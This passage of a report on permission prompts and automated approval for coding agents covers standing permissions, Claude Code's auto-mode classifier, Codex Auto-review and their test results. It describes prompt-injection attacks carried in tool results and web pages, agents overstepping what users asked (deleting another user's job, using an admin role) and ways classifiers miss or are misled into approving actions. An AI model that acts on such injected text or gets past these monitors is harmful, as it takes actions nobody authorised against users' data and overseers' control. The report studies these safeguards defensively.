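People don't ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from Firefox and Chrome to study how people responded to more than 25 million browser warnings about web pages. The warnings appeared during ordinary browsing, so the users' own computers and accounts were at stake.

| Warning | Share of Firefox warnings that users clicked through | Share of Chrome warnings that users clicked through |
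|---|---|---|
| The page may contain malware or be a phishing site | about 10% | about 25% |
| The browser can't verify the site's secure connection (an SSL warning) | 33% | 70% |

The Chrome figure for SSL warnings comes from Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*, a news report on the study. Wang and colleagues compare agent prompts to browser warnings and say that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings without reading them. No click-through rate in this field study is that high. People heeded between three quarters and nine tenths of the malware and phishing warnings.

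A click-through rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show which decisions were right. Someone who continues past an SSL warning may know that the site is their employer's and has a faulty certificate. The malware and phishing figures are better evidence that warnings work, because turning back is normally the right response when there is evidence that a page is dangerous.

The large gap between the browsers for the same type of warning suggests that design matters, but the comparison wasn't controlled. People choose their browser, so Firefox and Chrome users may have differed in how cautious they were or which sites they visited.

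The malware warnings also appeared only when the browser detected a specific reason for concern, so most people saw them rarely and had grounds to take them seriously. No redesign could give a routine permission prompt this advantage. An agent's harness typically shows one because a command belongs to a broad category, such as commands that aren't on a read-only list, and most commands in such a category are harmless.

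In the University of Toronto's phone research, people were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they didn't expect. Similarly, 63.6% of practitioners say they look harder at unexpected requests from agents. This also means people are most likely to let through harmful requests that seem to belong to the task.

Even after the study with 1,053 testers, Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice is consistent with the 13.6% result because the testers were in the middle of other work and had no reason to expect a dangerous command, while a person checking one change to a live database knows what is at stake and expects that they might have to reject it. The study didn't test that kind of review, so how many dangerous changes a person would catch under those conditions is still unmeasured.

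## Checking standing permissions and auto-approve settings

A standing permission is a rule or setting that lets later actions of a certain kind run without a new prompt. A user can create one while answering a prompt. In the test-fixing job, the dialog for `npm test` offers the option "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any text, so choosing this option allows every command that starts with `npm test`, in this session and in later ones in the same repository.

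People often create standing permissions to escape approval fatigue, and a good rule spares them from answering the same harmless question hundreds of times. But they are also approving commands they haven't seen. If somebody changes the project's list of tests next month, the standing approval of `npm test` will cover the new list too.

### What each kind covers and how long it lasts

The table shows the main kinds in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. `/permissions` is a command that the user types during a session.

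| Standing permission | What it covers | How long it lasts | Where to inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't ask again" for a shell command | Commands that match the pattern in the dialog | Until someone deletes the rule | `/permissions`, or `.claude/settings.local.json` in the repository |
| Approval of file edits for the session | Later file edits | Until the session ends | No settings file records it |
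| An allow rule that the user writes | Every call that matches the pattern | Until someone deletes the rule | `/permissions`, which also names the file that holds the rule |
| An allow rule that comes with a project | Every call that matches the pattern | From when the user trusts the project until someone deletes the rule | The trust dialog, then `/permissions` |
| `acceptEdits` mode | File edits and common file commands in the working directory, including deletion with `rm` | One session, or every session if the user makes it the default | The status bar, and `defaultMode` in the settings files |
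| `bypassPermissions` mode | Nearly everything | One session, or every session if the user makes it the default | The status bar, and `defaultMode` in the settings files |

Similar answers to Claude Code's prompts can last for different lengths of time. Approval of file edits ends with the session, but "don't ask again" for a shell command is permanent. If the user chooses "don't ask again" for a line that chains commands together, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each command that needed approval, up to five.

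Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the dialog can show everything the new rule would allow. Rules that users write by hand don't have this limit, so they can be much broader.

Other harnesses have similar controls. WorkBuddy's *Permission Rules* describes the agent CodeBuddy's `/permissions` panel, which also lists the user's rules and the settings layer each one comes from.

Users can grant a standing permission while answering a prompt that seems to be about something else. When a user approves a plan in Claude Code, the first option usually also switches the session to auto mode. If the user started the session with bypass mode enabled, Anthropic says the same option switches to bypass mode instead, with no further prompts. Trusting a new project activates any allow rules already in its settings, though the trust dialog lists them first.

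Users have to turn on bypass mode themselves, either when starting Claude Code or in their own settings. A project's settings can't enable it. The first time, Claude Code shows a warning with a prompt to accept responsibility. It records the user's acceptance and skips the warning in later sessions.

Soldani notes that resuming an old session in the terminal returns it to the user's normal starting mode rather than restoring bypass mode, but that subagents inherit bypass mode from the session that starts them. One setting can therefore remove the prompts for a whole group of agents. In a terminal session where bypass mode is available, plan mode doesn't block edits, so a user who switches to it as a precaution relies only on the model's instructions to prevent file changes.

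### Why permission to run Python covers almost anything

A permission pattern restricts only the parts of a command that it spells out. `Bash(git log *)` allows Git's history listing with any options, while `Bash(git *)` allows every Git command, including those that delete branches or push code to a server. `Bash(git * main)` also leaves the Git command itself open, even though it names the main branch. Claude Code warns about such rules at startup.

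Python and Node are interpreters, programs that run whatever code they are given. A rule such as `Bash(python *)` allows any Python command, whether its code sorts a list, deletes a folder or uploads a file. Anthropic therefore describes broad interpreter rules as essentially equivalent in practice to allowing every shell command.

Tools that run other commands cause the same problem. For example, `devbox run` starts a command inside a prepared development environment. According to Anthropic, the rule `Bash(devbox run *)` also matches `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the contents of the current folder. A safer rule includes the inner command, as in `Bash(devbox run npm test)`.

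Claude Code limits what an allow rule covers. A rule for one command doesn't cover a second command chained to it, and a rule for `find`, which searches for files, doesn't cover the options that delete what it finds. These limits do little when a rule allows an interpreter, because the whole script counts as one command.

A user who wants fewer prompts might understandably write such a rule. Agents often write scripts for a single use, and a narrow rule would match each script only once, so only a broad rule helps. A broad rule may be acceptable in a container with nothing valuable inside, but on a developer's own computer it covers everything the developer's account can reach.

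### How common broad permissions are

In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also reported that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had broad interpreter rules.

It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, 48% had given the agent nearly unlimited use of the shell, and almost everyone who wrote a shell rule wrote a broad one. If they are shares of rule writers, about 24% of all users had given it that access. Either way, a large minority of users had a rule that removed most of the shell prompts that matter.

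Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is harder to interpret because it combines people who once saved a rule for `npm test` with people who never see a prompt.

Bypass mode alone was the starting mode in 25% of interactive sessions. A few heavy users may account for many of those sessions, and some sessions probably ran in isolated containers, where Anthropic recommends using the mode. All these figures predate August 2026, when auto mode became the default on most plans, so current use may differ. But they show that unprompted work was common. Of the 290 damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 80 involved automatic approval.

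### Why auto mode sets broad rules aside

Allow rules take effect before auto mode's classifier, so the rule `Bash(python *)` would let every Python script skip review. Auto mode would then protect the user only from commands that the agent didn't put in a script.

When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules that let the agent run any shell command, any code in an interpreter, or any script through a package manager, as well as rules that let it start subagents. Narrow rules, such as one that allows only `npm test`, stay in force.

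The suspended rules remain in the settings files, and Anthropic says they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Suppose someone who added the rule `Bash(python *)` months ago switches from auto mode to Manual mode to review each step of a sensitive job. Python scripts now run without a prompt or a check by the classifier, so they get less review than they did in auto mode. Old rules are therefore worth checking even for people who rarely leave auto mode.

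### What happened when people wrote their own rules

Users could in principle make better decisions by setting an agent's permissions before it starts, when no prompt is interrupting them. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant for one scripted day of 18 actions. The user's requests required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading the user's private messages.

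Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a model reviewed the actions and passed the doubtful ones to the participant. In the third, participants began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

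| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Overreach prompts approved | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% | 142.1 s |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% | 120.0 s |
| Users' own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% | 128.8 s |

People who wrote their own rules had the least protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference stayed statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants completed most of the required actions under all three designs.

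The 53.9% for automated review is the share of overreach that participants caught, not the model's detection rate. The model, Claude Sonnet 5, had judged the 18 actions before the study and sent 10 of them to participants, including all 7 cases of overreach, which participants then approved nearly half the time. Removing the eight harmless prompts didn't noticeably improve people's decisions about the rest.

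The rules performed poorly because most of them decided nothing. The 35 participants wrote 140 rules and chose "ask" for 114 of them, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories. The 245 overreach actions these participants faced went as follows:

| Rule | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
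| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Users explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. Judged only by their rules, these users might have seemed cautious, since they had asked to decide nearly everything themselves.

It's unclear why people with rules approved more of the prompts they saw. Part of the reason may be that participants who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it, so they had no chance to refuse any. But this can't explain the weaker protection overall, since the 39.6% includes everything that "never" rules blocked. Choosing a rule may also have made people feel that the risk was already under control. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how much overreach they stopped.

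Some people also approved actions they had earlier rejected. Before the task, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle several example actions. The "ask" rules later produced 56 prompts for overreach that matched an example the participant had answered with "never". Participants approved 24 of them. Yan can't tell whether these people had good reasons to reconsider or found the request harder to refuse during a task.

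The categories made it hard to commit to a rule in advance. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the ride the user had requested. But this doesn't explain every "ask". Both private-data actions in the script were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without disrupting any required work, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. They couldn't know what the script contained, and keeping the option open may have seemed sensible.

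Having rules reduced the number of prompts but saved little time. Participants with rules saw 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but their total time, including writing the rules, was only 12.9 seconds shorter after adjustment. The confidence interval runs from 46.3 seconds shorter to 20.6 seconds longer. The saving could become substantial over weeks of use, because people write the rules once.

### How much weight Yan's results can bear

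The day was scripted and nobody's money or messages were at risk, so a participant might have approved $12 of imaginary travel insurance more readily than a real charge. Yan also classed an action as overreach if the user's requests didn't call for it, whether or not it was harmful. When participants reviewed every action, 30 of 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have liked the idea.

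Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the rules group to bring its size closer to the others. In the original random sample, which had only 16 people in the rules group, the rules blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). The later recruits therefore don't explain the result, although the size of the difference is uncertain because the group was small.

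A real product could also make mistakes when working out which rule applies to each action. Yan set the categories by hand for the experiment, then separately tested a model that labelled tools from their descriptions. In a simulation, "never" rules based on those labels failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so error rates on everyday tools might be lower.

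Yan's participants wrote rules that left almost everything to a later prompt, while many developers using Claude Code have written rules that leave far too little to prompts. This may be partly because the participants wrote their rules before seeing any prompts, whereas developers often write theirs to make the prompts stop.

### Reviewing and expiring standing permissions

This procedure is for Claude Code, but most of it works for any harness that lets users save rules. Changes made in `/permissions` apply from the agent's next tool call, so users can make them during a task.

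1. **List what is in force.** Open `/permissions` in each project and read every allow rule, noting which file holds it. Check the settings files for `defaultMode`, which may start every session in a permissive mode.
2. **Delete the broadest rules.** Remove any that allow the whole shell, an interpreter or a tool that runs other commands. If the work depends on one of them, replace it with the exact command, or move the work into a container.
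3. **Test the remaining patterns.** For each one, think of the most harmful command that would match. If you would want to see that command before it ran, narrow the rule or delete it.
4. **Settle the "ask" rules that have an obvious answer.** If you would always refuse, write a deny rule. If you would always approve, write a narrow allow rule. Keep "ask" for decisions that depend on the details.
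5. **Set an expiry date.** Saved shell rules have none of their own, so put a reminder in a calendar for the end of the project or once a month. When it comes up, clear the saved allow rules and keep the deny and ask rules. In Manual mode, restoring a rule you still need costs one prompt.
6. **Check that the prompts are back.** Switch to Manual mode and ask the agent to run something harmless that a deleted rule used to cover, such as a one-line Python script that prints the date. If no prompt appears, look for a matching rule in another settings file, or for a sandbox setting that lets commands run without asking.

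Administrators can prevent much of this build-up. Claude Code's managed settings, which users can't override, can disable bypass mode and make the organisation's own rules the only ones that apply.

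## Deciding whether a model should answer the prompts

People in the middle of other work approve most dangerous prompts, and the rules they write to avoid prompts often allow almost anything. A model can answer the prompts instead. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called the classifier approves or blocks the riskier tool calls, and the user sees only a few prompts. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) reported the launch on 24 March 2026 and described the mode as an alternative to the setting that skips all permission checks.

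### How auto mode decides

Suppose a user who shares a computing cluster with colleagues types "cancel my job". The agent lists the running jobs, picks the one with the closest name and issues a command to delete it. Anthropic adapted this example from its incident log. The command goes through up to five steps:

1. Claude Code checks the user's deny, ask and allow rules. Here, no rule mentions the cluster.
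2. If no rule settles the matter, reads and ordinary edits in the working directory run at once. Deleting a job is neither.
3. The classifier makes a fast check. It answers yes or no to blocking the command, without writing out any reasoning, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the command runs.
4. If the fast check flags the command, the classifier gets the same input again with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason carefully first. The server can reuse most of its work from the fast check, so the second check costs less than a fresh one.
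5. If the classifier still wants to block the command, Claude Code doesn't run it. The agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way, such as asking the user which job to cancel.

The classifier blocks this command because the user never said which job to delete, and the closest match could belong to somebody else.

The classifier's instructions have a fixed part, which explains how to judge an action, and three parts that users can change: what counts as trusted, what to block and which exceptions to allow. It first looks for a matching block rule, then for an exception, then for evidence that the user authorised the action. At launch, the default list had more than twenty block rules. They covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work.

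The instructions treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not permission to make the fix.

The classifier also has to judge what a command does, not just how it is worded. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can read the script in the earlier tool call, but it can't read a compiled program that was already in the project. This helps explain why, in the tests reported in *Shall We Approve?*, auto mode blocked harmful tools no more often than their harmless counterparts.

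### What the classifier reads

Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the project's `CLAUDE.md` file and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple reads and searches. It leaves out the agent's messages to the user and the results of the tool calls.

Anthropic withholds the agent's own words because they could mislead the classifier. The agent might claim, for example, that a file it is trying to delete is its own. Tool results are also withheld, because an attacker's instructions would usually arrive in them. If a web page contains instructions to send a password file to some address, the classifier sees only the agent's attempt to send the file, which the user didn't request, and not the page itself.

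This protection also withholds useful evidence from the classifier. In the cluster example, the classifier receives a job number but not the list of jobs, so it can't check whether the agent found the number there or made it up.

Anthropic tested two alternatives on its set of overreaching actions. Showing the classifier everything made its decisions worse, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. When the classifier was shown only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overreaching actions, but it blocked actions the user had clearly requested, because its input didn't include the requests.

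A separate program, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans tool results before the agent reads them. If a result looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe adds a warning to it. To succeed, an injected instruction must influence the agent despite the warning, and the resulting action must get past a classifier that was not given the instruction.

Since launch, Anthropic has given the classifier more facts from sources other than the agent. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs `git status` and gives the classifier the result. The classifier's input also includes whether a push is going to a public or private repository, because a push that is routine for a private repository could leak confidential code if the repository is public.

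The classifier checks a subagent's task, its riskier actions and its finished work. It checks the finished work because a harmless task can go wrong halfway through, for instance if the subagent reads a page with hostile instructions.

### Returning to manual approval

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes. Users can't change these limits.

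At launch, an unattended scripted run ended when it reached a limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code now blocks the action but lets the agent keep working. The limits therefore no longer stop an unattended agent from trying different routes to the same outcome, although the classifier still reviews each attempt that reaches it.

A user can also lift a block by approving the action in the conversation. The message has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous. For example, a user who allows a force-push, which replaces the history on the server, has to name the branch. The approval normally covers one action. Some blocks, such as those on sending secrets outside the organisation, stay in place whatever the user types, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally to go ahead.

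### The launch figures, and what 52 cases can settle

Anthropic published error rates for the fast check alone and for the two checks together:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 overreaching actions from real sessions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
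| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check reviews only actions that the first has flagged, so it can overturn blocks but can't add any. Adding it can therefore only lower the false positive rate and raise the false negative rate, or leave them unchanged.

Suppose that 20 of 10,000 actions are harmful. This share is invented, since nobody knows the real one. The fast check alone would block about 19 of the harmful actions and 848 harmless ones. Adding the second check, as auto mode does, would prevent about 808 of those mistaken blocks but let through about two more harmful actions. About 40 of the remaining 57 blocks, or roughly 70%, would still be mistakes, because harmless actions are so much more common.

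A mistaken block is less of a nuisance than an unnecessary prompt because nobody has to answer it, and Anthropic says the agent usually finds another way after one retry. But a product that blocked 8.5% of harmless actions would often hit its limit of twenty blocks in long sessions, and users might switch it off. Accepting the two extra misses to avoid this is reasonable for everyday coding, but much harder to justify if one of them deletes a production database.

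The 17% figure is very uncertain. It corresponds to 9 of 52 actions, and if those actions were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 30%. Relabelling one case would move the rate by 2 percentage points, and the increase from 6.6% to 17% is only about five cases. The 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over several runs.

A larger sample of the same kind would narrow the interval but wouldn't cover overreach that nobody notices. Anthropic had few cases because each one requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session. The 1,000 synthetic attempts allow a more precise estimate, but only for data leaks that the researchers generated.

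The 52 cases are more useful for understanding why the classifier fails. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't approved a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

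The current rule addresses this mistake by requiring an approval to name what makes the action dangerous. This should help, but the August announcement does not include a new miss rate for the 52 cases.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox where it can read files, edit within chosen folders and run local commands, but has no network access. It has to ask before doing anything outside these limits. With Auto-review on, another Codex agent answers most of these requests instead of the user, but a person still has to approve control of a desktop app. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as a change of reviewer that gives the agent no new permissions.

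The two products differ in what they review and what their reviewers read:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reviews | Calls that no rule or exemption settles | Requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly to leave the sandbox |
| What runs without review | Reads, ordinary edits in the working directory, and calls that an allow rule covers | Everything the sandbox allows, including shell commands |
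| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages, `CLAUDE.md` and the agent's tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results |
| When repeated blocks trigger a stop | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| What happens then | Claude Code asks the user, if there is one | Codex ends the turn |

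Codex's reviewer can read tool results and run its own read-only checks, so it could find out where a job number came from. But it also reads text that the agent or an attacker may have written to influence it.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, use 10,000 actions to illustrate how auto-review works inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Auto-review therefore reduced interruptions from 720 to 3, a factor of more than 200.

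Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI staff had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks requests that people would approve. The figure is much weaker evidence of safety, because people also approve harmful requests, and Auto-review may have been right to refuse some of the remaining 0.9%.

Trębacz and colleagues tested safety on synthetic cases. Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions where an injected instruction led the agent to try to run an attacker's code or send data out. The second figure falls to 90.2% when the set also includes deletions and data tampering, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious enough to block.

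These results don't show that Auto-review is better than auto mode at catching overreach. OpenAI invented its cases, while Anthropic's 52 came from real sessions, and the subtlest cases of overreach may be the hardest to invent.

Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Their own testers could sometimes mislead it into approving a command. They don't claim it protects against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could write an innocent-looking request or do harm inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not monitor.

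### Flagged sessions from ordinary use

In the August announcement that made auto mode the default, Anthropic reported on real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. All came from accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that scored at least 7 out of 10 for severity, a level that includes deleting rows from a production database. The rate in auto mode was 2.4%.

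Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. For example, people may have kept manual approval for production systems, where a mistake does more damage.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the system flagged in each mode. If it flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto-mode sessions, Anthropic's percentages would mean serious harm in about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto-mode sessions. Auto mode would then look better among flagged sessions but slightly worse overall. If the system flagged auto-mode sessions less often than manual ones, the real gap would be wider than the published one. Anthropic gives neither the number of sessions nor the flagging rates.

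The grader also adds some uncertainty, since it is a model and may misjudge what a user meant by a vague request. The result is still useful because it is the only large comparison that uses people's own projects. It is evidence against auto mode having caused a large increase in serious harm, but it can't establish that auto mode reduced it.

### Tests with planted attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Some got past the classifier, and Apollo shared a set of these with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more context. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

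Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This may slightly overstate the improvement, because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. If the old classifier had also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new rate on those would be about 8% after the two changes, so the improvement seems to extend beyond the examples Anthropic worked from. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless actions the strengthened classifier blocks, and part of the gain could come from blocking more of everything. Anthropic also warns that 7% isn't the miss rate for real work, because the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

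Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

The zero success rate under auto mode is mostly due to the models themselves. With permission checks bypassed and no other safeguards, only 0.09% of attempts against the recent Claude models succeeded, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The test shows more about Codex's reviewer, because 19.03% of attempts succeeded when GPT-5.6 Sol had full access. Auto-review cut that rate by more than two thirds.

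The scenarios may also have favoured Claude. The attackers refined them against Claude Opus 4.7, and newer Claude models may have learned to resist the same attacks as that model. However, attacks that work on one Claude model might also be more likely to work on its successors. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, so the test did not include either company's built-in browser protections. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

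If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But ten runs of the same scenario resemble each other, and if each scenario counts only once, the limit rises to about 4%. Neither limit applies to attackers who design new scenarios with auto mode in mind.

Willison responded that he would like more independent confirmation. He isn't sure how any version of auto mode could catch a malicious package that a project's ordinary instructions tell the agent to run. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, so that less depends on the classifier's judgement.

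### An independent test of auto mode

In one outside measurement, Ji and colleagues' AmPermBench, auto mode let through 81% of unsafe actions. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides another. It measures what a gate would allow if the agent asked, since a gate can look good merely because the agent never tries anything harmful.

Sharma and colleagues used 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles banking, travel, messages and office work. One task is to read a landlord's letter and update the rent payment. They generated tool calls that the task doesn't need, such as changing a different payment or checking the account balance, and recorded which ones each gate allowed. They weighted each unneeded call by its potential harm, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or another person.

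They compared auto mode with four systems from research projects. In the results below, Claude Sonnet 5 made or prepared the decisions for all five:

| Gate | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Legitimate calls refused | Fall in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 30.1% | 1.3% to 2.5% | 3.4 points |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 5.4% | 11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 32.3% | 21.6 points |
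| Progent | 10.3% | 13.3% | 0.0 points |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 29.4% | 35.1 points |

Auto mode was by far the most permissive gate and refused the fewest legitimate calls. It was only slightly stricter than a simple rule that lets each task use the tools it needs with any inputs, which would have allowed 35.5%. Auto mode still reduced the number of completed tasks, while Progent, which writes a list of permitted calls for each task and updates it as the work proceeds, allowed a third as much and caused no reduction.

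Anthropic, however, wants auto mode to block destructive, irreversible or unauthorised actions, not every call that a task could do without. Some unneeded calls, such as checking a bank balance, are usually harmless. When Sharma and colleagues gave every unneeded call the same weight, auto mode allowed 53.7% of them. When they weighted the calls by harm, the figure fell to 30.1%, which shows that auto mode concentrates on blocking the more harmful ones.

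AgentDojo includes injected instructions that succeed only if the agent makes particular calls. Auto mode would have allowed the necessary calls in 74 of 581 such attacks (12.7%), compared with 2.6% to 7.6% for the other four gates. This doesn't contradict the zero from Trajectory Labs, because that test covered the agent and the gate together, and an agent that ignores an attack never makes the calls. But the AgentDojo result suggests that the classifier would be a weaker barrier if an attack did take control of the agent.

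Sharma and colleagues had to test auto mode less directly than the others. They could score it only on the roughly nine in ten calls that the agent agreed to make, and the missing calls may include some of the most harmful. They also presented each call without the steps that would normally precede it. AgentDojo itself confirms only 27% of their labels, and the rest follow from how they built each call. Coding tasks might produce a different figure, although three runs on the same material gave almost identical results.

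### How other automated reviewers fail

Two further experiments tested other models as reviewers. Neither included auto mode or Auto-review, but both found problems that could affect any automated gate.

A model reviewing requests can look safe because it fails to give readable answers. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers identical requests with different evidence of permission, such as a refund by someone whose authority was still valid or had been withdrawn. Half of the 160 test requests were permitted and half were forbidden. With one detailed answer format, the small model Qwen3.5-9B approved none of the 80 forbidden requests, but 58 of them were blocked only because the system treats an unreadable answer as a refusal. Only 10 of the 80 permitted requests went through.

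When the researchers forced the model to answer in a valid format, it still approved none of the forbidden requests in that run, and it approved 71 of the permitted ones. A report of a low miss rate should therefore include the false positive rate and the number of failed reviews. Auto mode also denies an action when its server returns no verdict, so somebody who counts its blocks could mistake failed reviews for decisions to block.

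Adding a second reviewer may not help. Of 1,215 requests from published access rules, the larger Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved only one. When Jing and colleagues also required approval from a safety model, it corrected that mistake but refused 171 permitted requests that Qwen had allowed. The same safety model had answered all 160 requests in the other test correctly, so its good results on one kind of permission didn't carry over to another.

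Clearer rules can reduce missed hazards and false alarms at the same time. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 22 fast models that answer fixed questions with probabilities, along with two general models. The models checked synthetic tool calls against 23 rules, such as whether a call permanently deletes data. When each rule had a one-sentence definition, Jev 1.14 detected 89.3% of the hazards but interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. Its false alarm rate was only about 2.5% per rule, but an alarm from any of the 23 rules interrupts the work.

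Beno then added examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover. Detection rose to 98.2%, and interruptions fell to 4.8% of harmless actions. On scenarios written later, detection rose from 84.6% to 95.6% and interruptions fell from 15 to 4 of 60 harmless actions. Three strong models kept most of the benefit when ordinary paragraphs replaced the lists of examples, so for them the extra information about each rule's limits seems to matter more than its format.

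This suggests that a vague rule can cause both missed hazards and false alarms, and that teams that customise auto mode should state what each rule covers and what it doesn't. Beno works for a company that sells an approval product, and models wrote and labelled the test cases. A model that does well on these cases may do worse on the messier commands in a real project.

### The case for and against making it the default

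A default matters most to people who never choose a setting. When Anthropic announced the change, it kept the existing mode for anyone who had picked one, though it asks some users once whether they want to switch. The change therefore mainly moves people who were answering prompts, and doesn't automatically move those who had chosen to bypass every check.

For most users, Anthropic's argument for auto mode is persuasive. Its testers refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Users who had saved broad allow rules benefit too, because auto mode suspends those rules. It has also stopped serious mistakes inside Anthropic, such as when a user asked for read-only access to billing and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control.

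The argument for letting a model answer prompts is weaker for people who read them. When auto mode launched, Anthropic wrote that replacing careful manual approval with it was arguably a step backwards. A careful reviewer knows things that aren't in the transcript available to a classifier, such as which server a colleague is using that afternoon. The switch to auto mode may also surprise such a reviewer, since Claude Code announces it with a single notice.

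Auto mode also encourages people to leave agents working for longer, which gives the agents more chances to do harm. In the testers' figures, people let through 86.4% of harmful actions and auto mode let through 11%, so an agent would have to attempt almost eight times as many harmful actions before auto mode let through more in total. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode let through 81% on ambiguous tasks, where an increase of about 7% in attempts would be enough. The second comparison assumes that people would still catch 13.6% of harmful actions on those tasks, which nobody has tested. Auto mode therefore has a large benefit for obvious dangers, but its benefit for ambiguous ones is unproven.

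Anthropic reports that customers on Team and Enterprise plans who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. The adopters chose the feature themselves, so busier or more enthusiastic teams may account for some of the difference.

When people review their own prompts, one may catch what another misses. If a shared classifier misses a certain kind of action, it may miss it for everybody, and an attacker who discovers the gap can use it repeatedly. But Anthropic can correct the gap for every user at once, as it did after Apollo's tests, while there is no such way to make thousands of people more attentive.

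The evidence supports auto mode as a default for routine work that people would otherwise approve by reflex, but it doesn't support removing people from decisions where one mistake would do serious damage. Soldani points out that scheduled jobs can run with every connected credential while a classifier, not a person, approves their actions. An ask rule still produces a prompt in auto mode, so a user could let the classifier handle ordinary commands and personally approve each deployment in the same session.

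### Where the rollout stands

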